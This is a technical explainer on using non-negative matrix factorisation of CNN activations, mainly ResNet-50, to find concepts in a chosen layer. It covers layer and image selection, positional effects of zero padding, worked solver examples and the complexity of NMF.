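# Non-negative matrix factorisation of CNN feature maps for finding concepts in a chosen layer

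## What the method does and the terms it needs

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two much smaller non-negative tables. Researchers who study convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of network for recognising images, apply NMF to the numbers that one layer computes from a set of pictures. This produces a short list of patterns, each with a map of where it occurs in each picture. Many of the patterns match things a person would recognise, such as a head, a wheel or a patch of grass, although the method uses no labels for them.

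Suppose someone has fifty photographs of dogs and wants to know how ResNet-50, a widely used CNN that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, represents them shortly before its output. They run the photographs through the network and stop at the last layer that still has a spatial grid. For each photograph, this layer produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, so the whole set gives about five million numbers. They then run NMF with the number of patterns set to five, which produces five heat maps per photograph. One might be bright over the muzzle in every picture, another over the ears, another over the legs, and the last two over grass and carpet. NMF does not label the patterns, so the person names them by looking at the maps.

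That example is invented, and tidier than most real results. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, measured how well such maps fit. For dogs, they tested only the whole animal, using a single pattern. A box around the bright region matched the true box in 67% of pictures, where a match means that the overlap exceeds half of the area the two boxes cover together. For cows, they tested parts, using three patterns over roughly 140 photographs. They named the patterns head, neck and torso, and leg after looking at only five of the photographs. The overlap with hand-drawn outlines, again as a share of the combined area, was 41% for the head, 59% for neck and torso and 22% for the legs. The method does find parts, but their edges are blurred and the legs fit poorly.

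### The parts of a convolutional network

An image enters a CNN as a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each layer turns one grid of numbers into another by applying the same set of small feature detectors at every place. Each detector is called a *channel*, and the number it produces at one place is an *activation*. For each image, a layer with c channels and an output grid h cells high and w cells wide produces an array of h × w × c numbers, called the *feature map*. (Some authors use that term for the output of a single channel, but here it always means the whole array.) Each cell of the grid is a *position* and holds a vector of c activations, just as a pixel holds a vector of three colour values.

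The grid generally shrinks in later layers, and the network's designer chooses the number of channels. Collins and colleagues report 256 or 512 channels for many deep layers, and ResNet-50 ends with 2,048. Channels in early layers detect edges and textures, while those in later layers detect shapes and parts of objects. The *network head* is all the layers after the one under study, which turn its activations into the final answer.

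Each position depends on a limited region of the input image, called its *receptive field*. A detector that covers 3 by 3 cells, placed on top of another that covers 3 by 3 pixels, depends on 5 by 5 pixels. The region keeps growing with depth, and grows faster where a layer skips cells as it moves along. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the receptive field at the end of ResNet-50 as 483 pixels wide. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so a single late position can depend on the entire photograph. Neighbouring positions have centres 32 pixels apart, which gives the 7 by 7 grid, and pixels near the centre of a receptive field carry more weight than those at its edge because they have more paths through the network. These facts loosely justify painting a position's value onto its own square of the photograph, but a bright cell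 over a dog's ear does not prove that the ear alone caused it.

Most CNNs follow their layers with the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature map taken after a ReLU therefore contains no negative numbers, as NMF requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations because these can be negative. This objection applies to the many networks without a ReLU at the layer of interest, but not to a CNN layer read after its ReLU.

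### Why not read the channels one at a time

Some channels have a plain meaning. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, found detectors in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that seem to correspond to floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. They chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, but even there a layer has hundreds of channels, more than a reader can take in, and tens of thousands of separate activations once each channel is split by position. Many channels also rise and fall together. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ slightly in the ear's droop, length and surroundings, so a list of channels would include the same ear several times.

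A single channel may also respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues mention units that respond to both cats and cars. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower. They traced which channels of the preceding layer drove it for each class and compared the two profiles by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was 0.47, just below the 0.5 cut-off they set for calling a channel polysemantic (having several meanings).

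Their next experiment is better evidence than the cut-off. They made two copies of the channel and removed from each copy the incoming connections that mattered mainly for the other class. One copy then closely followed the original channel's responses to clock pictures and barely responded to cauliflower, while the other did the reverse. If the channel had been detecting something that clocks and cauliflowers share, removing the inputs for one should have damaged the response to the other.

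Hesse and colleagues list two possible causes. The network may encode a distinction in a combination of channels rather than in any single one. Or it may encode more distinctions than it has channels, so things that seldom appear together, such as a beak and a car mirror, can share a channel. In either case, it makes sense to look for a combination of channels.

### The factorisation

To look for such combinations, one first lays the feature maps of all n images out as a single table, with one row for each position and one column for each channel. This is the *activation matrix* V. It has n × h × w rows and c columns, or 2,450 by 2,048 for the fifty dogs. In the notation of Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the factorisation reads

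V = SP + U

Each of the k rows of P is a *concept direction*, a list of c non-negative weights, one per channel. S has one row per position and k columns, one per direction. Its entries, the *concept scores*, give the amount of each direction present at each position. The product SP is the reconstruction of V, and U is the *residual*, the difference between V and SP. The user chooses the *number of concepts*, k, and an algorithm then searches for the non-negative S and P that minimise the sum of the squared entries of U.

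Three channels and two concepts are enough to see the arithmetic. Let an "ear" direction be (2, 1, 0) and a "grass" direction (0, 1, 3). A position at the edge of an ear, with some lawn behind it, scores 1.5 for ear and 0.2 for grass. Its reconstruction is

1.5 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1, 3) = (3, 1.7, 0.6)

If the network's actual values there are (3.1, 1.6, 0.6), the residual is (0.1, −0.1, 0). Of U, S and P, only U can have negative entries. Both directions include the middle channel, so its value of 1.6 could come from an ear, some grass or a mixture, and we need the other two channels to determine which. The factorisation can therefore handle a channel like number 1660, provided that other channels distinguish the clock from the cauliflower.

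With k = 5, the dog example needs 12,250 scores and 10,240 weights in place of 5,017,600 activations. To get the heat maps for one concept, one reshapes its column of S into n grids of h by w cells and enlarges them to the size of the photographs. For a photograph outside the set, one keeps P fixed and solves only for the scores, a smaller problem known as *non-negative least squares*.

### What counts as a concept

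The factorisation does not guarantee that what it finds is a concept in the everyday sense, and authors define "concept" differently. Schwalbe (2022), in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, uses the word only for notions that people can express in ordinary language, such as "eye" or "striped". Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, acknowledge that a precise definition is hard and instead list three properties they want: examples of a concept should mean something to people, resemble one another, and matter for the prediction.

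NMF guarantees none of these. Here, a *concept* is a concept direction together with the image regions that score high on it. This definition does not require that a person can recognise the concept. On motorbike photographs, two of the three concepts that Collins and colleagues obtained were the top and the bottom of the wheels, a division that the human annotators of those images had not made. Olah and colleagues note that some familiar sights lack a good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

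Whether the network's output depends on a concept is another separate question, called *concept importance*. Using a related method, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the lettering on police vans mattered for the classification but the asphalt under them did not, even though anyone can recognise asphalt and it appears in almost every picture. An easily named heat map is therefore poor evidence of how the network decides. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) treats the gap between the concepts that make sense to people and those a model uses as a major worry for the whole family of methods.

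### Where the method came from, and its letters

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), popularised the idea that a direction in a layer can stand for a concept. The user must first choose a concept, such as "striped", and collect examples of it along with random images. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets by their activations in the layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. TCAV then reports the share of a class's images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the class score.

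In March 2018 Olah and colleagues dropped that requirement by running NMF on the activations of one image, but the resulting groups of channels had to be recomputed for each new image. Later that year Collins and colleagues extended the approach to sets of images, with the same directions shared across a set, and called it Deep Feature Factorization (DFF). They believed they were the first to factorise activations in this way. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE, which cuts the images of one class into segments, clusters the segments by their activations, discards outliers and ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues replaced the clustering with NMF in their method, ICE. ICE also feeds the reconstruction SP to the network head to measure *fidelity*, which is how closely the output on SP matches the output on V. CRAFT, in 2022, factorises the activations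 of image crops, averaged over positions, so each row of its matrix represents a crop.

Later work has mostly kept this form. *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations* (2025) applies the position-by-position version, nearly unchanged, to CNNs that read tissue slides. *FACE* (2025) changes the objective so that the concepts also preserve the classifier's predictions, and *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) keeps the non-negative scores but ties the directions to language. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most methods that find concepts without labels amount to writing activations as scores times directions, and differ only in their constraints. Clustering also fits this form, but it allows each row only one non-zero score, whereas NMF allows any mixture without negative values.

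The papers share the equation but not the letters, which is a nuisance for anyone who reads more than one of them.

| Quantity | ICE | DFF | CRAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | V | A | A |
| Concept scores | S | H | U |
| Concept directions | P, as rows | W, as rows | W, as columns |
| Number of concepts | c′ | k | r |
| Residual | U | no letter | no letter |

From here on, this report uses ICE's notation, except that k replaces c′. U is the easiest letter to misread because it holds the scores in CRAFT and the residual in ICE. The meanings of W and H also vary between papers. The pathology paper uses W for the scores and H for the directions, and DFF does the reverse.

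## Choosing the layer and building the activation matrix

To build the activation matrix V, the user chooses a layer, a set of photographs and what each row should describe, then rearranges the layer's output into a table. This section explains the rearranging first because it hardly depends on those choices.

### Flattening the feature maps

Running 300 photographs of dogs, each 224 by 224 pixels, through ResNet-50 and taking the output of the last block's final ReLU gives an array of 300 × 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers. Flattening merges the first three dimensions into one, so the 49 positions of the first photograph become rows 1 to 49, those of the second become rows 50 to 98, and so on. The activation matrix V has 14,700 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 30.1 million numbers. With ten concepts, S has 147,000 entries and P has 20,480, so the factorisation needs 167,480 numbers, about 180 times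 fewer than V.

Flattening changes no values. Counting from zero, the cell in grid row i and column j of photograph m becomes row 49m + 7i + j of V, and applying this rule in reverse gives the heat maps. A common mistake in PyTorch, which stores channels before height and width, is to reshape the array without first moving the channels to the end. The resulting matrix has the right size, but each row mixes values from different channels and positions.

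Rows from different places can go in the same matrix because a CNN applies the same weights everywhere. Column 1,660 holds the output of the same detector in every row, although Zhang and colleagues note that each row has a different receptive field, which overlaps with those of its neighbours. The photographs can differ in size, since a larger one adds more rows.

V has no column for where a row came from. Collins and colleagues call it a "bag of features" and point out that one can shuffle the rows without affecting the factorisation. To see why, let Π be any reordering of the rows. Then

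ΠV = (ΠS)P + ΠU

and the squared entries of ΠU have the same sum as those of U. A set of concept directions that fits V therefore fits the shuffled matrix equally well, and each score simply moves with its row.

The alternative is one row per photograph, with 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 columns. A direction would then have a separate weight for each channel at each position. TCAV, an earlier method that learns a direction from labelled examples, uses the layer in this form. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed that such directions can become tied to a location. They trained some of them on examples that had the concept in only one part of the picture, such as red shapes on the left. They then measured the size of each direction's weights at each position and found that it was largest roughly where the concept had appeared in the examples, so a vector labelled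 "red" could mean "red on the left". With one row per position, a direction has only 2,048 weights, one per channel, so it cannot be tied to a location in this way.

### Choosing the layer

Since object parts appear in late layers, someone looking for muzzles or wheels will usually start near the output. The price is a coarser map. For the same 300 photographs, the four blocks of ResNet-50 give these matrices:

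| Block | Grid | Channels | Pixels between positions | Rows of V | Numbers in V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 940,800 | 240.8 million |
| Second | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 235,200 | 120.4 million |
| Third | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 | 58,800 | 60.2 million |
| Fourth | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 | 14,700 | 30.1 million |

Collins and colleagues compared layers of VGG-19, an older CNN with sixteen convolutional layers in five blocks. They used five sets of photographs, showing elephants, the Taj Mahal, pyramids, gymnasts and the Statue of Liberty, and outlined the parts by hand. They factorised each set, turned each concept's heat maps into outlines by keeping roughly the top quarter of its values, and measured the overlap with the hand-outlined part that matched best. The average overlap differed clearly between blocks, which they had expected because deeper features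 carry more meaning. Within a block, a later layer was not always better. This suggests that the choice of block matters much more than the choice of layer within it.

Because each concept's outline covers about a quarter of the pixels, a part that covers 5% of them cannot have an overlap score above 20%, however well the concept locates it. This limit applies to all layers, so it affects the comparison between them less than the absolute scores. The score is also higher when a concept matches the parts a person chose to outline, whether or not the network uses those parts.

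In the same study, the last layer of ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, had clearly lower overlap than the last layers of the VGG networks. Its grid is 7 by 7 for a standard photograph, compared with 14 by 14 for VGG-19. The coarser grid may explain some of the gap, but the experiment does not separate its effect from differences in what the two networks have learned.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the last layer because it has the highest-level concepts and because so little of the network follows it that one can estimate more accurately how much each concept matters. In ResNet-50, only an average over positions and one linear layer follow, which makes those estimates exact. However, they state the last layer's suitability as an assumption. All their experiments use the final block of ResNet-50 or of Inception-V3, another image classifier, so they provide good evidence that the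 last layer works but do not compare it with the layer before.

However, Fel and colleagues argue that different concepts blend as they approach the output, because a classifier has to bring the activations of same-class pictures together to separate its classes. A direction in the last layer may then cover several things that a person would want to keep apart. To separate them, Fel and colleagues take the pictures that score high on an unclear concept and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.

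Nicolson and colleagues give reasons to doubt that different layers represent the same underlying concepts. They proved that adding a vector to one layer's activations can have the same effect, for every input, as adding another vector in a later layer only if the layers in between are linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly each time the first vector is added. A trained network is unlikely to meet that condition. For the concept "striped" in ResNet-50, even a direct search for the best matching vector left an error, though the ordinary "striped" vectors of the two layers matched better than random ones did.

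A concept's measured effect can depend on the layer. At a late layer of ResNet-50, TCAV indicated that stripes raised the scores for tiger and leopard. At earlier layers it indicated no sensitivity to stripes, although simple classifiers could detect them with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. Across sixteen concepts and six classes, the layers split evenly on the direction of the effect in only 2.1% of cases. These vectors came from labelled examples, not NMF, but the proof holds for any vector. A "head" from the third block and a "head" from the fourth are therefore different directions with possibly different effects, so it makes sense to state the layer with every concept and check important findings at a second layer.

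The choice is limited to layers with non-negative values, since others need a different treatment.

### Choosing the images

The smallest set is a single photograph, as in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. At the last block of ResNet-50, it gives only 49 rows. With ten concepts, the scores and directions together contain 20,970 numbers, compared with 100,352 in the original matrix, a reduction of less than five times. A more serious problem is that you can't tell from one picture which things appear together by accident. If a dog's only visible ear lies against a red cushion, nothing in the matrix separates "ear" from "ear on red cushion". The groups therefore fit that picture and do not carry over to others.

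A few pictures may be enough. Collins and colleagues obtained recognisable parts from sets as small as five, though these sets were easy because all the pictures in a set showed the same subject on the same occasion. When they ran the method with four concepts on ordinary photographs of motorbikes, one concept highlighted people, who appear in 60% of those photographs.

This happens because the squared error over all the rows is smallest when the few directions represent whatever fills many rows or produces large activations. If lawn covers half of every photograph, half the rows come from lawn. Collins and colleagues warn that with a single concept, the direction may represent the background instead of the object. A rare feature, such as a collar on two dogs out of 300, is unlikely to get its own direction, even if the network relies on it heavily for those two dogs.

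Zhang and colleagues use the images of one class at a time. Most rows then describe parts of the same kind of object, and the recurring directions are likely to represent parts such as eyes, ears or wheels. Explaining a whole network this way takes a separate factorisation for each class, so they ran 1,000 for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and 200 for classes of birds. Because the runs are independent, the "wheel" found for buses need not be the same direction as the "wheel" found for cars.

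For the images of one class, such as shovels, Fel and colleagues take every picture that the network classifies as a shovel, even if people labelled it as something else. They want to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the data, and using only correctly classified pictures would hide the model's biases and failures.

CRAFT's best-known example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon, which ResNet-50 classifies as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error mainly to two concepts: dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow and which the network apparently matched to the astronaut's suit. Both concepts make sense only as things the network associates with shovels, and the second reflects the people in shovel pictures more than the shovels themselves.

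Selecting by prediction leaves out pictures of real shovels that the network mistook for something else. Someone who wants to know why the network misses shovels needs those pictures too, so the safest set for studying both kinds of error contains every picture with either the label or the prediction. One can score a left-out picture afterwards with the directions fixed, but anything in it that was absent from the original set has no direction of its own. It ends up in the residual or raises the score of whichever direction it resembles.

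### Choosing what a row describes

In CRAFT, each row represents an image crop instead of one position in a feature map. Fel and colleagues enlarge each crop to the network's full input size, run it through the network separately, and then average the activations over positions.

The use of rectangular crops is a reaction to ACE, an earlier method that cuts pictures into irregular segments. ACE has to fill the area around each segment with a uniform value, which can introduce artefacts. A rectangular crop needs no filling, and it is more like the images the network saw in training, because modern training methods already use crops.

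Crops take more computation. Getting 14,700 rows takes 14,700 passes through the network with crops, but only 300 with positions, one for each photograph. A crop also has a single score for each concept instead of a map, so Fel and colleagues need a further technique to trace that score back to particular pixels.

Averaging over a crop also mixes concepts. Suppose half the positions in a crop match the "ear" direction (2, 1, 0) from the earlier example and the other half match "grass" (0, 1, 3). The row for the crop is then (1, 1, 1.5), an even mixture of the two. Rows for single positions at this layer are already mixtures because their receptive fields are so large, but averaging adds more mixing unless the crop contains only one thing.

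A compromise is to use small windows of neighbouring positions, which provide more context than a single position. Schwalbe describes a method that does this for labelled concepts. In NMF, a 3 by 3 window would give rows of 18,432 numbers, and the directions would again contain some spatial layout, but only within the window.

Any vector of c activations can be scored against the directions, even if it was not one of the rows used to find them. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a method for detecting attempts to fool a biometric check, keeps the directions fixed after the discovery step and computes concept scores at every position of each picture. It also rescales each concept's map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The rescaled map contains negative values, and it shows how far each position lies above or below that concept's average in the picture, not the amount of the concept there.

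### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

Fel and colleagues also object to position rows. They write that Zhang and colleagues' method finds localised concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. They make this claim while discussing earlier work and report no experiment on it in the main text.

Taken literally, the objection cannot be right, because V does not record where a row came from. For fixed concept directions, a row's best scores depend only on that row, so two grass cells with the same 2,048 activations fit the directions equally well wherever they are. NMF can separate two grass cells only if their activations differ, which might happen for three reasons.

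One is a matter of arithmetic at the border. A detector that covers 3 by 3 cells needs neighbours on every side, and at the edge of the grid some are missing. Most CNNs fill the gap with zeros, a practice known as *zero padding*. Imagine a strip of seven identical cells, each with the value 1, and a detector that adds every cell to its two neighbours. Three layers of this give

2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2

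5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5

13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13

Although the picture is uniform, by the third layer the values vary with each cell's distance from the edge. This detector responds the same way at both ends, but many real detectors do not. A detector for "dark above, bright below" responds along the top border of an evenly bright picture, because the padding above it counts as dark, and gives zero along the bottom. In a 7 by 7 grid, 24 of the 49 positions are on the border.

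Context is another reason, because the activations at a position at the end of ResNet-50 can depend on the whole photograph. Grass at the bottom often has a dog above it, while grass at the top may border on sky. The grass itself may also look different, since grass near the top of a typical photograph is further away and has a finer texture.

Evidence for the border effect is strong. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained a small add-on to turn the network's activations for any photograph into the same picture, a smooth gradient from top to bottom. On new photographs, the rank correlation between the add-on's output and the true gradient was 0.95 with ResNet-152 and 0.82 with VGG-16 (1 is a perfect ordering). It was only 0.13 when the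 add-on received the photograph itself instead of the activations.

They repeated the test on completely black images, which contain no visual cues to location, and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.85. The position signal must therefore come from the network's own computation, and they identify zero padding as the source. In a larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues found that networks without padding do not encode position.

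These results do not quite settle the question for NMF, because the add-on in the 2020 study combined five layers and used 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, while a row of V covers a single position in a single layer. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) ran a closer test in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed a small picture somewhere on a black canvas, ran it through a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and tried to predict the picture's location from the last feature map. Their read-out used the same weighted sums of channels at every position and then averaged over all positions, so it could not use the arrangement of the grid. It still recovered the location, so the channel values must have contained that information.

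Some networks rely on this positional information. The same study tested a ResNet-50 version of DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel of street scenes. The researchers ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each changed when they mirrored the picture. Removing the top 100 lowered the network's overlap score from 74.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing 100 random channels lowered it to 73.4%. Removing 500 channels lowered it to 64.7% for the top-ranked channels and 70.5% for random ones. Street scenes have a fairly fixed layout, so position is more useful to this network than to a classifier of dog photographs. Mirroring only tests sensitivity to left-right position.

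So the activations of identical grass can differ from place to place, and the split that Fel and colleagues describe is possible. It is much less certain that the split actually happens, because none of the position studies ran NMF, and a trained read-out can detect differences far too small to have much effect on a sum of squared errors. With ten directions available, NMF will use two of them for grass only if that reduces the error more than using the second for, say, the dog's legs. The risk of a split should therefore grow with the number of concepts.

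The maps that Collins and colleagues published are mixed evidence on whether location dominates. One direction was active on a gymnast's legs in several poses, which would be odd if it did. The split of the motorbike wheels into top and bottom suggests an effect of location, but context explains that split at least as well as padding does, because the bottom of a wheel has road beneath it wherever the motorbike is in the picture.

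Cropping removes two of the three causes. Once a piece of lawn fills the frame, its original location and surroundings are gone, and the padding is the same for every crop. Averaging over positions is not enough on its own, since the ResNet-18 experiment did that too and the location could still be recovered. Even in a crop, distant grass has a finer texture than near grass, and a person might well accept the two as separate concepts.

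If two grass concepts look suspiciously similar, a researcher can test whether the border effect could have split them by pasting the same patch of grass near the top and near the bottom of a plain background, then computing the scores with the directions fixed. If the patch scores high on one concept at the top and on the other at the bottom, the border effect is enough to cause the split. If its scores barely change, the cause is either the surroundings or the grass itself, and scoring crops of the original photographs will show which.

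## Computing the factorisation

With V built and k chosen, the problem for the solver is:

minimise ‖V − SP‖²_F, subject to S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

The symbol ‖·‖²_F, the *squared Frobenius norm*, stands for the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

### The objective on a small example

For one position, let v be the row of c activations and s the row of k scores. The reconstruction of v is sP, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between v and sP over the channels. The error for the whole matrix is the sum of these errors over all positions. Each position has its own scores, but all positions share P, so P has to be a compromise between them.

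Here is a matrix with five positions and three channels, small enough to work through by hand:

| Position | Activations (row of V) | Scores (row of S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 2, 4) | (0, 2) |
| 5 | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1) |

With the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) as the rows of P, SP equals V and the error is 0. An all-zero reconstruction would have an error of 62, the sum of the squared entries of V. With real activations, the error is almost always above 0. Doubling a direction and halving its scores leaves SP unchanged, so even an exact factorisation is not unique.

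Reconstruction error can be measured by squared error or by a divergence, which sums a log(a/b) − a + b over every true value a and its reconstructed value b. *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 2000), the paper behind the best-known solver, covers how to minimise both. Reconstructing 10 as 9 and reconstructing 1 as 2 both give a squared error of 1, but their divergences are about 0.05 and 0.31, so an error of the same size counts less when the activation is large. ICE, DFF and CRAFT all use squared error.

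### Finding the scores when the directions are known

Finding the scores when P is fixed is the easy half of the problem. For example, if P holds the two directions above and a new position has activations (6, 5, 4), finding its best non-negative scores is a non-negative least squares problem with two unknowns. Scoring a new photograph with a 7 by 7 grid means solving 49 such problems independently.

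Lee and Seung's rule starts from any positive scores and repeatedly multiplies each one by a ratio:

sᵢ ← sᵢ × (vPᵀ)ᵢ / (sPPᵀ)ᵢ

The numerator measures how much the activations overlap with direction i, and the denominator measures the same overlap for the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of the direction, the ratio is above 1 and the score grows. For (6, 5, 4), the numerators are 17 and 13. With starting scores of (1, 1), both denominators are 6, so the first round gives scores of 17/6 and 13/6.

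| Round | Scores | Reconstruction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | 29 |
| 1 | (2.83, 2.17) | (5.67, 5, 4.33) | 0.22 |
| 2 | (2.95, 2.06) | (5.90, 5.01, 4.12) | 0.03 |
| Limit | (3, 2) | (6, 5, 4) | 0 |

Each round multiplies the non-negative scores by ratios of non-negative numbers, so no score can become negative. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts from the scores, which can make them negative.

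No scores reconstruct the position (0, 3, 0) well. The best are (0.5, 0.5), which reconstruct it as (1, 1, 1) and leave a residual of (−1, 2, −1). The squares of the residual add up to 6, and those of the activations to 9, so two thirds of the squared norm stays in the residual. The heat maps would show a moderate amount of both concepts at this position, although it resembles neither. Because the scores don't measure how well the concepts fit, it is a good idea to look at a map of the residual as well.

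### Why the error never rises

The multiplicative rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each score. The gradient of half the squared error is sPPᵀ − vPᵀ, and moving each score sᵢ against it with step size sᵢ / (sPPᵀ)ᵢ gives exactly the rule above. These steps can be large and could easily overshoot, so the rule needs a proof that it does not increase the error.

Seen as a function of the scores, half the squared error is a bowl, F, whose curvature is the matrix PPᵀ. Lee and Seung construct a second bowl, G, which touches F at the current scores and lies on or above it everywhere else. Moving to the lowest point of G then cannot increase F:

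F(new) ≤ G(new) ≤ G(old) = F(old)

G replaces PPᵀ with a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are (sPPᵀ)ᵢ / sᵢ, so G can be minimised separately for each score. A single division gives the minimising value, and the multiplicative rule sets the score to that value.

In the example, PPᵀ has 5 on the diagonal and 1 off it. At the scores (1, 1), the diagonal matrix has 6 in both places. If the two scores move by a and b, the gap between the bowls is

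½(6a² + 6b²) − ½(5a² + 2ab + 5b²) = ½(a − b)²

which is never negative. In general the gap is a sum of such squares with weights taken from PPᵀ and the current scores. The weights are non-negative because P and s are, so the proof depends on the same constraint as the method. In the first round F falls from 14.5 to 0.11, while the lowest point of G is 0.33. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, provides a guide to the proofs for readers who find the original too terse.

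### Coordinate descent

The default solver in scikit-learn, the Python library that most people use for NMF, is *coordinate descent*. It changes one score at a time, moving it straight to its best value given the others, or to zero if that value is negative:

sᵢ ← max(0, [(vPᵀ)ᵢ − Σ sₗ(PPᵀ)ₗᵢ] / (PPᵀ)ᵢᵢ), where the sum runs over all l other than i

For (6, 5, 4), starting again from (1, 1), the first score becomes (17 − 1)/5 = 3.2 and the second becomes (13 − 3.2)/5 = 1.96. The next sweep gives (3.008, 1.998), which is much closer to (3, 2) than the result of two rounds of multiplication.

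The two solvers also treat absent concepts differently. For the position (4, 1, 0), ordinary least squares would give the second concept a score of −0.17. Coordinate descent sets that score to zero in the first sweep and reaches the best non-negative scores, (1.8, 0), in the second. The multiplicative rule shrinks the second score from 1 to 0.17 to 0.07 and so on, but never reaches zero.

One shortcut is to solve the ordinary problem and replace negative scores with zero. Here that gives (1.83, 0), which is slightly worse than (1.8, 0) because the first score was calculated to offset a negative second score that is now zero. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* uses the shortcut only to get starting scores for new images, then refines them with *projected gradient descent*, which takes an ordinary gradient step and sets any negative results to zero.

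Both solvers can update the scores from the products VPᵀ and PPᵀ without using V directly. For the 300 dog photographs with ten concepts, computing VPᵀ takes about 301 million multiplications, but a sweep over all 147,000 scores then takes only about 1.5 million. The scikit-learn routine that runs the sweep, written by Blondel and Dupre la Tour in *_cdnmf_fast.pyx*, therefore takes these small products as input. In a hand-coded multiplicative rule, S(PPᵀ) is better than (SP)Pᵀ, which gives the same numbers but first builds a matrix as large as V.

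Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver because they needed to differentiate through it, and scikit-learn does not return all the quantities this requires. Their solver uses the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which keeps two copies of each factor. One copy is fitted to the data and may contain negative values, while the other must be non-negative. The algorithm gradually brings the two copies together.

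### Learning the directions as well

To find P, the solver exchanges the roles of the two matrices. It improves the scores with the directions fixed, then the directions with the scores fixed, and repeats. In matrix form, the multiplicative rules are

S ← S ∘ (VPᵀ) / (SPPᵀ)

P ← P ∘ (SᵀV) / (SᵀSP)

where ∘ and / work entry by entry.

Suppose the solver starts factorising the five-position matrix with the directions guessed as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). With the best non-negative scores for these directions, the error is 6.33. With those scores fixed, the best directions are (1.35, 0.69, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.69, 1.35), and the error falls to 0.11. Apart from a difference in scale, which the scores compensate for, the new directions are already close to the original directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

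Each half of the problem is *convex*, meaning that between any two candidates, the error never rises above the straight line joining their errors. A convex problem has no false minima, so a solver that can find no further improvement has found the best answer for that half. The joint problem is not convex. If it were, the midpoint of two perfect answers would also be perfect. In the example, swapping the two concepts in both S and P gives a second perfect answer. Halfway between the two answers, both directions are (1, 1, 1), and each position has two equal scores. The reconstructions are then (1, 1, 1) for positions 1 and 3 and (2, 2, 2) for the other three, with an error of 20.

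Without the sign constraints, the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard matrix method, would find the best approximation directly. Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that the constraints make the problem NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every matrix would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

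Vavasis considered the exact version of the problem. If a non-negative matrix can be reproduced exactly with k directions of any sign, but no fewer, can it also be reproduced exactly with k non-negative directions and non-negative scores? *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* (2008) explains why minimising the squared error is at least as hard as answering this question. The smallest possible error is zero exactly when the answer is yes, so finding the minimum would also settle the exact version.

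Some authors cite Vavasis for NP-completeness, which would also require that a proposed factorisation can always be checked quickly. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) notes that he left this question open, and proves that NMF is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

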